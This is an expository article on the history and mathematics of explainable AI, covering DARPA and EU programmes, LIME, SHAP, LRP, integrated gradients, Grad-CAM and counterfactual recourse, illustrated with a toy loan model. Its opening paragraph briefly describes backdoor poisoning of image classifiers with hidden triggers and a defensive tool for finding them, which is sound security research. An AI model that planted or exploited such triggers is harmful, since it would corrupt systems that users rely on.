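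Carnegie Mellon University's team applied explanation to computer security. An attacker can "poison" a classifier during training so that it works normally until a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in an image. The team built a tool that helps a person find and test possible triggers. In September 2020, a person using it outperformed the automated detectors of the time. The team also found that exploiting a poisoned model does not require the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could do it. DARPA pursued this work with TrojAI, a programme on poisoned models run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency.

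### Europe's projects

The European Union funded research on explainable AI through grants to individual scientists, doctoral training and large research networks, rather than through a single programme like DARPA's.

| Project | Dates | EU funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Awarded in 2019; latest report runs to September 2025 | €2.5 million | Methods for explaining black-box decisions |
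| NL4XAI | October 2019 to September 2023 | €2.8 million | Training 11 doctoral researchers in explanations in everyday language |
| TAILOR | September 2020 to August 2024 | €12.0 million | Scientific foundations for trustworthy AI |
| HumanE-AI-Net | September 2020 to August 2024 | €12.0 million | Collaboration between people and AI |

The first grant went to Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa. KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* records the award from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers. Her proposal, preserved in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, begins with a wealthy friend who applied for a credit card and was surprised by how little credit the bank offered. The teller could not explain it, so the friend went to the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his score. After a long investigation, he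 found that it had done so because a previous owner of his house had bad credit.

The core of the project is a method called LORE (Local Rule-based Explainer). It generates artificial cases similar to the one in question, runs them through the black box and fits a small decision tree to the resulting classifications. The tree provides a rule that explains the decision and at least one rule that would have led to a different decision. LORE relies on the assumption that a model can be very complicated overall and still behave simply for cases close to the one being explained.

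The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so LORE could examine them all. The lender refuses people who combine high debt with a late payment, short employment or both, and approves everyone else. A tree that split first on debt and then on late payments would give those two as the reasons for the applicant's refusal. It would also indicate that she would have been approved without the high debt, which is correct, since her score would have been 62. A tree that split on employment second would match all eight decisions equally well but give high debt and short employment as the reasons, so even a perfect match with the model's decisions does not settle which reasons the applicant should hear.

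CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* lists about 150 publications, 14 doctoral theses and a shared software library among the project's results. The researchers also studied trust with more than 200 health professionals. LORE first appeared in a 2018 paper, before Giannotti received the grant, and the group used the EU's money to extend the method to images, medical records and data that change over time. The claim that LORE outperforms its competitors comes from the project's own report.

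The University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain coordinated NL4XAI, a doctoral network that studied explanations users could question and discuss in ordinary language. CiTIUS's *Natural language to make artificial intelligence self explaining* lists ten universities, two national research institutions and six companies as partners, including Accenture and the telecoms company Orange. The network's official objective, in CORDIS's *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, presents a right to explanation under EU law as settled, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, although scholars were still disputing that right.

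TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net were much larger, but explanation was only part of their work. Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TAILOR, which had 54 partners in 20 countries. Its EU funding was about €55,000 per partner per year, a small fraction of what DARPA expected to pay each team. CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* reports more than 100 articles from the first 18 months, but only slightly more than 14 involved two or more partners. The pandemic prevented meetings during that period, so the figure may understate how much the partners later worked together. The network's lasting products include a research roadmap for 2022 to 2030 and a *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* lists explainability as one of the handbook's six topics, alongside safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability.

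HumanE-AI-Net had 53 partners at its launch, including Airbus and SAP, according to idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020). It organised its research as small projects across several disciplines. One team built augmented-reality glasses that show surgeons images of a pancreatic tumour during an operation. The network also founded an annual conference on collaboration between people and AI, first held in 2022. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* lists no explanation method among the main results, so it would be misleading to count all of the network's €12 million as spending on explainable AI.

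National and regional governments also funded some work. In Belgium, a Flemish project ran from October 2019 to December 2021 to help local companies make their AI products easier to understand and control. According to Hasselt University's *eXplainable AI for end users and developers*, the project was limited at first to neural networks, statistical models and decision trees, but could add other techniques if the companies needed them.

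### Soldiers, citizens and manufacturers

Official documents partly support the view that the Americans wanted explanations for soldiers while the Europeans wanted them for citizens. DARPA refers to "future warfighters" on its page, and Giannotti proposed a legal and ethical framework for the GDPR's provisions on explanation.

DARPA also had civilian uses in mind. Gunning told TechTalks (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019) that the agency likes technologies that benefit both defence and civilians, and the study with radiologists is an example. In Europe, EFFRA's *XMANAI* lists €6.0 million of public funding for explainable AI in manufacturing, more than twice Giannotti's grant. NL4XAI planned to protect commercially useful results with licences or patents. The European and American research communities also overlapped, since the universities of Amsterdam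 and Edinburgh belonged to DARPA teams.

European and American research also overlapped in its methods. LORE and DARPA's model induction both fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one. The EU project TRUST-AI, which started in 2020, criticised that approach and looked for models that would be fully explainable without losing predictive power. The aim described in GSI's *TRUST-AI* is close to DARPA's second strategy.

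The DARPA and European programmes differed mainly in organisation. DARPA funded a limited number of teams generously, gave them a common framework for experiments and appointed an outside evaluator. This produced far more evidence about users, although about 85% of the participants worked unsupervised and many were not specialists in the task. The European projects involved more institutions and set their own tests. They produced trained researchers, a conference and a shared vocabulary, but their results are even harder to compare with one another than those of DARPA's teams.

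Public funders were still interested in explainable AI in 2025. DevelopmentAid listed a €15 million EU call, *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, as awarded in June 2025. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DARPA lead new research on interpretability.

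## Methods that attribute a prediction to its inputs, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published five methods of feature attribution, which explain a model's output with numbers. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, need only a model's inputs and outputs in their basic form, so they work on any kind of model. The other three, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, use the internal calculations of a neural network. LORE explains a decision with a rule rather than numbers.

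The loan model shows why such numbers are hard to define. The reference applicant scores 80 and the refused applicant 44, a gap of 36 points. One way to divide the gap is to give the reference applicant each of the refused applicant's problems separately. High debt alone lowers her score by 10 points, a late payment by 6 and short employment by 12. These reductions add up to 28 points, which leaves 8 points of the gap unexplained.

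Another way is to start with the refused applicant and remove one problem at a time. Her score rises by 18 points without the high debt, by 14 without the late payment and by 12 without the short employment. The total of 44 is too high because removing either the high debt or the late payment cancels the extra 8-point deduction, so this method counts it twice. Adding one factor at a time never triggers that deduction.

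### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from the University of Washington. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar cases. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
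2. Create thousands of variants by removing some of the parts at random. In an image, LIME greys out patches.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely the variant resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using no more than a fixed number of parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

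Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is a variant and π(z) is the variant's weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite if g uses too many parts. They calculate the weight as π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the variant and the original. σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so if it is small, only the variants most like the original have much effect on the result.

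LIME can explain any black box that produces an output. On a laptop, it took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

For the loan model, LIME could use all eight possible applicants instead of drawing variants at random. If they all have equal weight, the best-fitting sum is

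82 − 14D − 10L − 12S

This gives the refused applicant 46, although her real score is 44, and it is also wrong by 2 points for each of the other seven. Now suppose the neighbourhood is so narrow that it includes only the refused applicant and the three people who differ from her in one factor. The best fit becomes

88 − 18D − 14L − 12S

The new sum is exactly right for those four people, but gives the reference applicant 88 instead of 80.

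Short employment counts for more than the late payment in the wide neighbourhood and for less in the narrow one. They tie at −12 at a width in between, where every changed factor cuts a variant's weight to one third. A lender that used LIME to choose the reasons in a letter could therefore reverse the order of these two by adjusting σ, without changing how it scores applicants.

On a real model, LIME's explanation also varies with the random choice of variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty from LIME's sampling and fitting. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still warns that LIME can capture noise rather than the model's behaviour if the neighbourhood is unsuitable.

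Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, the parts of the input that LIME removes may not correspond to what affects the prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches will not reveal this. Second, the black box may behave so irregularly, even close to the original case, that no weighted sum fits it. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the variants and showing users the result. In the loan example, this measure would show the error of 2 points in the wide neighbourhood but no error in the narrow one, where it would be based only on the four applicants used to fit the sum.

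### SHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee, also from the University of Washington, set out to derive the weights from stated principles. Their method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and colleagues, among others, had already applied the formula to predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extends a method of theirs.

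The idea is to add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and to average the change that each factor makes when it enters. The Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! × (M − |C| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

M is the number of factors. The sum runs over every set C of the other factors, including the empty set, and |C| is the number of factors in C. In the loan model, v(C) is the score of an applicant who has only the problems in C. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in C come before i.

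For high debt, there are four sets to consider:

| Problems already present | Score before adding high debt | Score after | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | −10 | 1/3 |
| Late payment | 74 | 56 | −18 | 1/6 |
| Short employment | 68 | 58 | −10 | 1/6 |
| Both | 62 | 44 | −18 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value of high debt is therefore

φ(D) = (1/3)(−10) + (1/6)(−18) + (1/6)(−10) + (1/3)(−18) = −14

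The same calculation gives −10 for the late payment and −12 for short employment. With the −14 for high debt, these add up to −36, the whole gap between the two applicants. High debt enters after the late payment in half of the orders and before it in the other half, so the two factors share the extra 8 points equally.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties:

- *Local accuracy* requires the attributions, added to the starting value, to equal the model's output. Here 80 − 14 − 10 − 12 = 44.
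- *Missingness* requires a factor that is absent to receive zero. An applicant who has never paid late gets no points for late payments, good or bad.
- *Consistency* concerns changes to the model. If the lender raised the deduction for short employment from 12 to 15, the number of points attributed to short employment could not fall.

They prove that, among explanations that give each factor one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values have all three properties. The proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. LIME, with its usual weights, must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases. The equal-weight fit to the loan model violates local accuracy because it gives the applicant 46.

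The theorem is correct, but it assumes that an explanation should give one number per factor, and no such list can show that 8 of the points came from a combination. High debt lowers the score by either 10 points or 18, depending on whether there is a late payment, so the value of −14 does not match any change an applicant could experience. If the refused applicant read "high debt: −14" as a forecast of what she would gain by paying off her debt, she would underestimate the gain by 4 points.

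#### What it means for an input to be absent

Unlike most models, the loan model has an obvious starting point, which is an applicant with no problems. A model can't run without an input such as an applicant's age or income, so SHAP replaces a missing input with an average. It calculates the model's expected output when only some of the applicant's details are known, starting from the average output when none are known. Programs often simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another.

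The choice of comparison group changes the attributions. Suppose a quarter of the lender's applicants have short employment, and the lender compares the refused applicant with all applicants. If the factors are independent, short employment accounts for 12 × (1 − 0.25) = 9 points instead of 12, because applicants lose an average of 3 points for it. If nearly everyone had short employment, it would account for almost nothing. US lenders also have to choose a comparison group when they pick the principal reasons for an adverse action notice.

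Assuming that inputs are independent can also distort the attribution. If a program varies age and length of employment separately, it will run the model on 22-year-olds with thirty years in the same job. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless, but they still count in the average.

#### Why exact calculation is slow

Each factor can be present or absent, so M factors have 2^M possible combinations. Twenty factors have about a million, and thirty have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows.

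Programs therefore approximate. The simplest way is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Lundberg and Lee's own method for black boxes, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME. They proved that LIME's fit produces exactly the Shapley values if the penalty for complexity is zero and the weight of a combination with k of the M factors present is

π = (M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

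"M choose k" is the number of ways to pick k factors out of M. The weight is infinite when no factors or all factors are present, so the fitted sum must equal the starting value in the first case and the actual output in the second. In the loan model, the other six combinations get equal weights, and the fitted sum is 80 − 14D − 10L − 12S. In practice, Kernel SHAP fits the sum to a sample of the combinations.

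LIME's equal-weight fit produced coefficients that matched the three Shapley values, but only because the loan model's extra deduction involves just two factors. If the model deducted another 12 points from anyone with all three problems, each factor's Shapley value would fall by 4 and its equal-weight LIME coefficient by 3.

Other versions save time by using the structure of a particular kind of model. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the Shapley values follow directly from the weights. Deep SHAP passes approximate values back through a neural network, and the later Tree SHAP handles models built from decision trees.

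### Three rankings of the same reasons

The methods so far give these numbers for the refused applicant:

| Calculation | High debt | Late payment | Short employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each problem alone to the reference applicant | −10 | −6 | −12 | −28 |
| Remove each problem alone from the refused applicant | −18 | −14 | −12 | −44 |
| Shapley values | −14 | −10 | −12 | −36 |
| LIME-style fit, all eight applicants weighted equally | −14 | −10 | −12 | −36 |
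| LIME-style fit, refused applicant and three nearest neighbours | −18 | −14 | −12 | −44 |

Short employment is the most important reason in the first row, the least important in the second and in between in the third. The loan model is completely known, and every number in the table is arithmetically correct, so better access to the model would not remove the disagreement.

The rankings differ because the calculations measure different things. Adding each problem to a clean record shows how much the lender deducts for it in isolation, which might interest someone reviewing the lender's policy. Removing each problem from the applicant's record shows how much she would gain by fixing only that one, which she needs to know if she wants to apply again. Shapley values divide the whole gap between two people's scores among the problems, which suits an auditor who wants every point accounted for.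 LIME's fit describes how scores vary among similar applicants, so the result depends on who counts as similar.

If a letter only lists "high debt, short employment, late payment" in order of importance, the applicant can't tell which of these questions the lender asked. The order matters to her if she can deal with only one or two of the problems.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Explaining a neural network's image classifications by treating it as a black box is slow, because even a small picture has thousands of pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues instead used the network's own calculations in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Most of the team worked in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University.

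Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output, for instance its score for "cat", and calls this number the relevance of the last neuron. It then passes the relevance backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

R(i ← k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) / Σ a(h)w(h,k)

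R(k) is the relevance of neuron k, and a(i)w(i,k) is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k. The sum in the denominator covers all the neurons that feed into k. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes a relevance of 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. A neuron in an earlier layer adds up the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds into, and the process repeats.

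The total relevance should stay the same from one layer to the next, so the pixels' numbers should add up to the output. Colouring each pixel by its number produces a *heat map*. Positive numbers mark evidence for the class and negative numbers mark evidence against it. In a picture of a handwritten 2, for example, the upper arc counted against the answer "6".

The formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 5 and −4.9, it would pass back 50 and −49. One remedy is to add a small number to the denominator, but some of the relevance is then lost. Another is to distribute relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, giving each group a fixed share. The two remedies can give different heat maps. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this kind of variation by defining LRP as a set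 of conditions that more than one algorithm can satisfy.

### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the Google researchers Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected to LRP because its attributions can depend on how a network performs a calculation, even when the results are identical. They argued that two networks with the same output for every input should always receive the same attributions, a requirement they call *implementation invariance*.

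Two small networks that reproduce the loan model illustrate the problem. Both use max(0, …), a common operation in neural networks that replaces a negative number with zero.

Network A: 80 − 18D − 6L − 12S + 8 × max(0, D − L)

Network B: 80 − 10D − 14L − 12S + 8 × max(0, L − D)

Both networks give all eight applicants the same scores as the original formula. For the refused applicant, D and L both equal 1, so the last term is zero. If the constant 80 is set aside, LRP's basic rule attributes −18 to high debt, −6 to the late payment and −12 to short employment in network A. In network B, the attributions are −10, −14 and −12. The main reason given for her refusal changes from high debt to the late payment, even though her score is the same. Exact Shapley values would be the same for both networks, since they depend only on the scores.

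An obvious alternative is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradients do not depend on how a network performs the calculation, but they can miss an input's influence where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0.

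Integrated gradients solve this by starting from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ [∂F/∂x(i) at b + α(x − b)] dα, with α running from 0 to 1

F is the network, x is the actual input and b is the baseline. In the flat function above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from b to x and 0 for the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

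Applying the method to the original loan formula requires letting D, L and S take values between 0 and 1. The gradient for high debt is −10 − 8L. It equals −10 at the reference applicant and −18 at the refused applicant, the same numbers obtained earlier by adding and removing high debt. Its average along the line is −14, which is the attribution for high debt. The late payment gets −10 and short employment −12. These attributions match the Shapley values. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*.

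Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree, for example on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, when the baseline is 0 for both and the actual values are 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to it. The Shapley value attributes half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, acknowledged that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

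Speed is a stronger argument for integrated gradients. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in just one of the orders that the Shapley formula averages over requires 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Because the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the picture, it also avoids images that combine some pixels from one with some from the other, which may look unlike anything in the training data.

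The user still has to choose the baseline. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is a black image, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, but many baselines may meet that condition.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used axioms to justify their method, integrated gradients, because they distrusted experiments. If changing the most highly rated pixels fails to change the output, the attribution may be wrong, the network may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be too unnatural, and they could find no experiment that separated these causes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other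 researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is the only one to satisfy its axioms. They supply four sets of axioms that single it out among a defined class of methods.

### Grad-CAM

Users often want to know which region of an image mattered to a prediction, and numbers for single pixels can be hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech developed *Grad-CAM*, a method for finding such regions, and published it at a conference in 2017. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for patterns and record each pattern's location in a grid called a feature map. The later layers detect more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve their rough position.

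The method first measures how important each feature map in the last convolutional layer is for a chosen class c, by averaging the gradients of the class score y over all the positions in the map:

α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y(c)/∂A(k, position)

A(k) is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM then adds the maps together, weighted by their importance, and discards negative values:

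heat map = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k))

The resulting map is coarse, a grid of 14 by 14 cells for two networks popular at the time, enlarged to cover the picture. The method can highlight different regions for different classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" each highlight the named animal, whereas some earlier methods gave nearly identical maps for both. The method needs no retraining and only one backward pass through part of the network.

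Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heat maps with a slower method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was low, but higher than for the three earlier methods they tested. Grad-CAM is also of little use to a lender, because a list of debts and late payments has no image regions to highlight.

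### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Attribution methods have helped developers discover that a model with good test results relied on the wrong features of its inputs. The best-documented case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a neural network with an older classifier that used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a standard measure of how well a classifier finds the right pictures) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier.

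The researchers then produced LRP heat maps for both. The network's map highlighted the horse. The older classifier's map put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Many of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Since it appeared in the test pictures as well as the training pictures, relying on it improved the test results.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the tag on about one fifth of the horse pictures and confirmed its effect by editing images. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do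 arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

The researchers used the heat map to find the tags, which nobody had noticed before because people seldom look through thousands of training images. They still needed the edited pictures to show that the classifier depended on the tag, because a bright corner on a heat map could have been an artefact of LRP itself.

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is also slow and unreliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heat maps so a person can review a few typical ones. It identified four ways the older classifier recognised horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also revealed that the neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the border its developers had added to make the pictures square, a flaw people had missed when they checked the heat maps by hand.

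Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a gender-based shortcut in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

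LIME exposed a similar problem in text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% right in testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the posts' headers. On web pages from other sources, it got only 57.3% right. A second classifier, trained without many of these misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most online workers who saw explanations for both could tell which would do better in the real world, without needing to know machine learning.

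In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to find out whether people would notice the flaw. The example is often retold as an accidental discovery. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow and copyright tags are easy cases because anyone who sees them highlighted knows that they should not matter. But if an attribution highlights a loan applicant's length of employment, a loan officer cannot tell by looking whether it should affect the prediction.

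### Which methods are still in use

SHAP and LIME are still in common use. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists both among five widely used methods, and *From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls them the two most widely adopted post hoc techniques, although it cites a 2020 paper for this. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) offers more direct evidence from interviews with 15 experts who build language software. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

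Grad-CAM is still used in medicine, where many models work with images. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 of the studies it covered and Grad-CAM in 7, more than any other method. These samples are small and come from particular fields, but in all of them SHAP is now the most popular of the five methods, and LRP is not among the leading methods in any.

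Practical advantages help explain SHAP's lead over LIME. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that LIME needs more computation than specialised versions of SHAP, such as Tree SHAP, and is less stable. SHAP's numbers also add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so a user can at least check that nothing is missing. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared four methods and reproduced a model's predictions most closely from SHAP's explanations and least closely from LIME's.

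## Counterfactual explanations and interpretable models, 2017 to 2019

A loan applicant who learns that she lost 14 points for high debt, 12 for short employment and 10 for a late payment still does not know what would get her the loan. Between 2017 and 2019, some researchers proposed telling people which changes would have led to a different decision. Others argued that organisations making serious decisions should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes.

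### The nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell illustrated the first idea with a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find it, a program looks for the input x′ that solves

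min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the person's actual record, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between two records. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from the target, and the second when x′ is very different from x. The program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Software that trains models by adjusting their parameters can also run this search, which keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data instead.

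The result depends on how the program measures distance. The three researchers recommended

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies from person to person. Dividing a change in input k by MAD(k) makes the change count for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few inputs, and these solutions are easier to explain.

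This formula does not work for the yes-or-no inputs of the loan model, because their median absolute deviation is normally zero. The simplest substitute is to count the changes:

| Change to the refused applicant's record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the high debt | 62 | Approved |
| Remove the late payment | 58 | Refused |
| Remove the short employment | 56 | Refused |
| Remove the late payment and the short employment | 70 | Approved |

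The nearest counterfactual is that she would have got the loan without the high debt.

### What people can learn without seeing the model

Wachter and her co-authors thought an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They argued that people can do all three without knowing a model's internal logic. A loan applicant who learns that she was refused because of her low income can check whether the lender had the right figure. This explanation reveals little about the lender's formula, so the lender has less reason to withhold it as a trade secret. The lender could even promise to approve her if she meets the stated terms by a certain date.

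"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" called for organisations to offer such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where the GDPR's narrow definition of an automated decision did not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union used similar reasoning in a 2025 ruling on credit scoring. The applicant does not need to see inside the model, but whoever runs the researchers' own program needs access to it, because the algorithm uses the network's gradients.

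They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. The program looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, it suggested an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. The distance they recommended gave more sensible results. For one black student, the program changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and the race from black to white.

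In the published examples, the program changed the race of both black students and of none of the white students, which exposed a bias in the network. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the inputs. The researchers accepted that testing a system for discrimination requires statistics on many decisions.

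### Changes that are impossible or unhelpful

The nearest counterfactual may not help the person who receives it. If a loan applicant cannot reduce her debt, she needs to know about the other route to approval. Wachter and her co-authors suggested giving several counterfactuals. Rudin replies that the most useful one is the change the applicant would find easiest, which the lender rarely knows. The applicant herself may not know whether she would find it easier to save money or look for a better-paid job until she tries.

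The method also treats inputs as independent, although they often change together. Someone who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with her new employer, which the lender may count against her. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she applies again.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with impossible changes directly. They defined *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can actually influence. Their method solves

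minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a set of changes to her record x, and A(x) contains only the changes open to her. Her age cannot change, for example, and her level of education can only rise. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the program either finds the cheapest successful change or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The search that Wachter and her co-authors designed cannot provide such a proof, because a search that finds nothing may simply have missed a solution.

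In the loan model, suppose the lender never deletes a late payment and the applicant cannot reduce her debt. Longer employment would raise her score to only 56, so she has no recourse as long as the lender keeps the model.

Ustun and his co-authors measured the difficulty of recourse by the largest percentile shift a person must make on any input. A difficulty of 0.25 means a shift of at least 25 percentiles on some input. They trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying how strongly the training discouraged using many inputs. This setting hardly affected the models' errors, but the median difficulty of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. A developer could restore recourse by recording only recent defaults.

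A second experiment excluded people under 35 from the training data. For young adults, the median cost under the resulting model was 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models were simple and readable, so transparency does not guarantee that a person can do anything about a decision.

Possible changes can still be bad advice. For one 28-year-old, the changes the program listed included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This described the model correctly, but nobody would expect another late payment to make her a more reliable borrower.

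### A rule with its exceptions

LORE, the method from Pisa that fits a small decision tree to cases resembling the one in question, combines a reason with counterfactuals. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate those cases with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. It starts with copies of the person's record, swaps values between them, changes some at random and keeps the records with the highest value of

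fitness(z) = [1 if z has the required outcome] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

The program runs once to find similar records that get the same decision and once to find similar records that get the opposite one. After ten rounds it has about 1,000 records, concentrated near the point where the black box changes its decision.

In one of the group's examples, a lender refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path through the tree shows that he was refused because he is 25 or younger, is a clerk and earns 900 or less. The program then selects the paths to approval that require the fewest changes. He would get the loan if he earned more than 900 or had a different kind of job. Such a rule covers a range of cases, whereas the search by Wachter and her co-authors returns one specific record.

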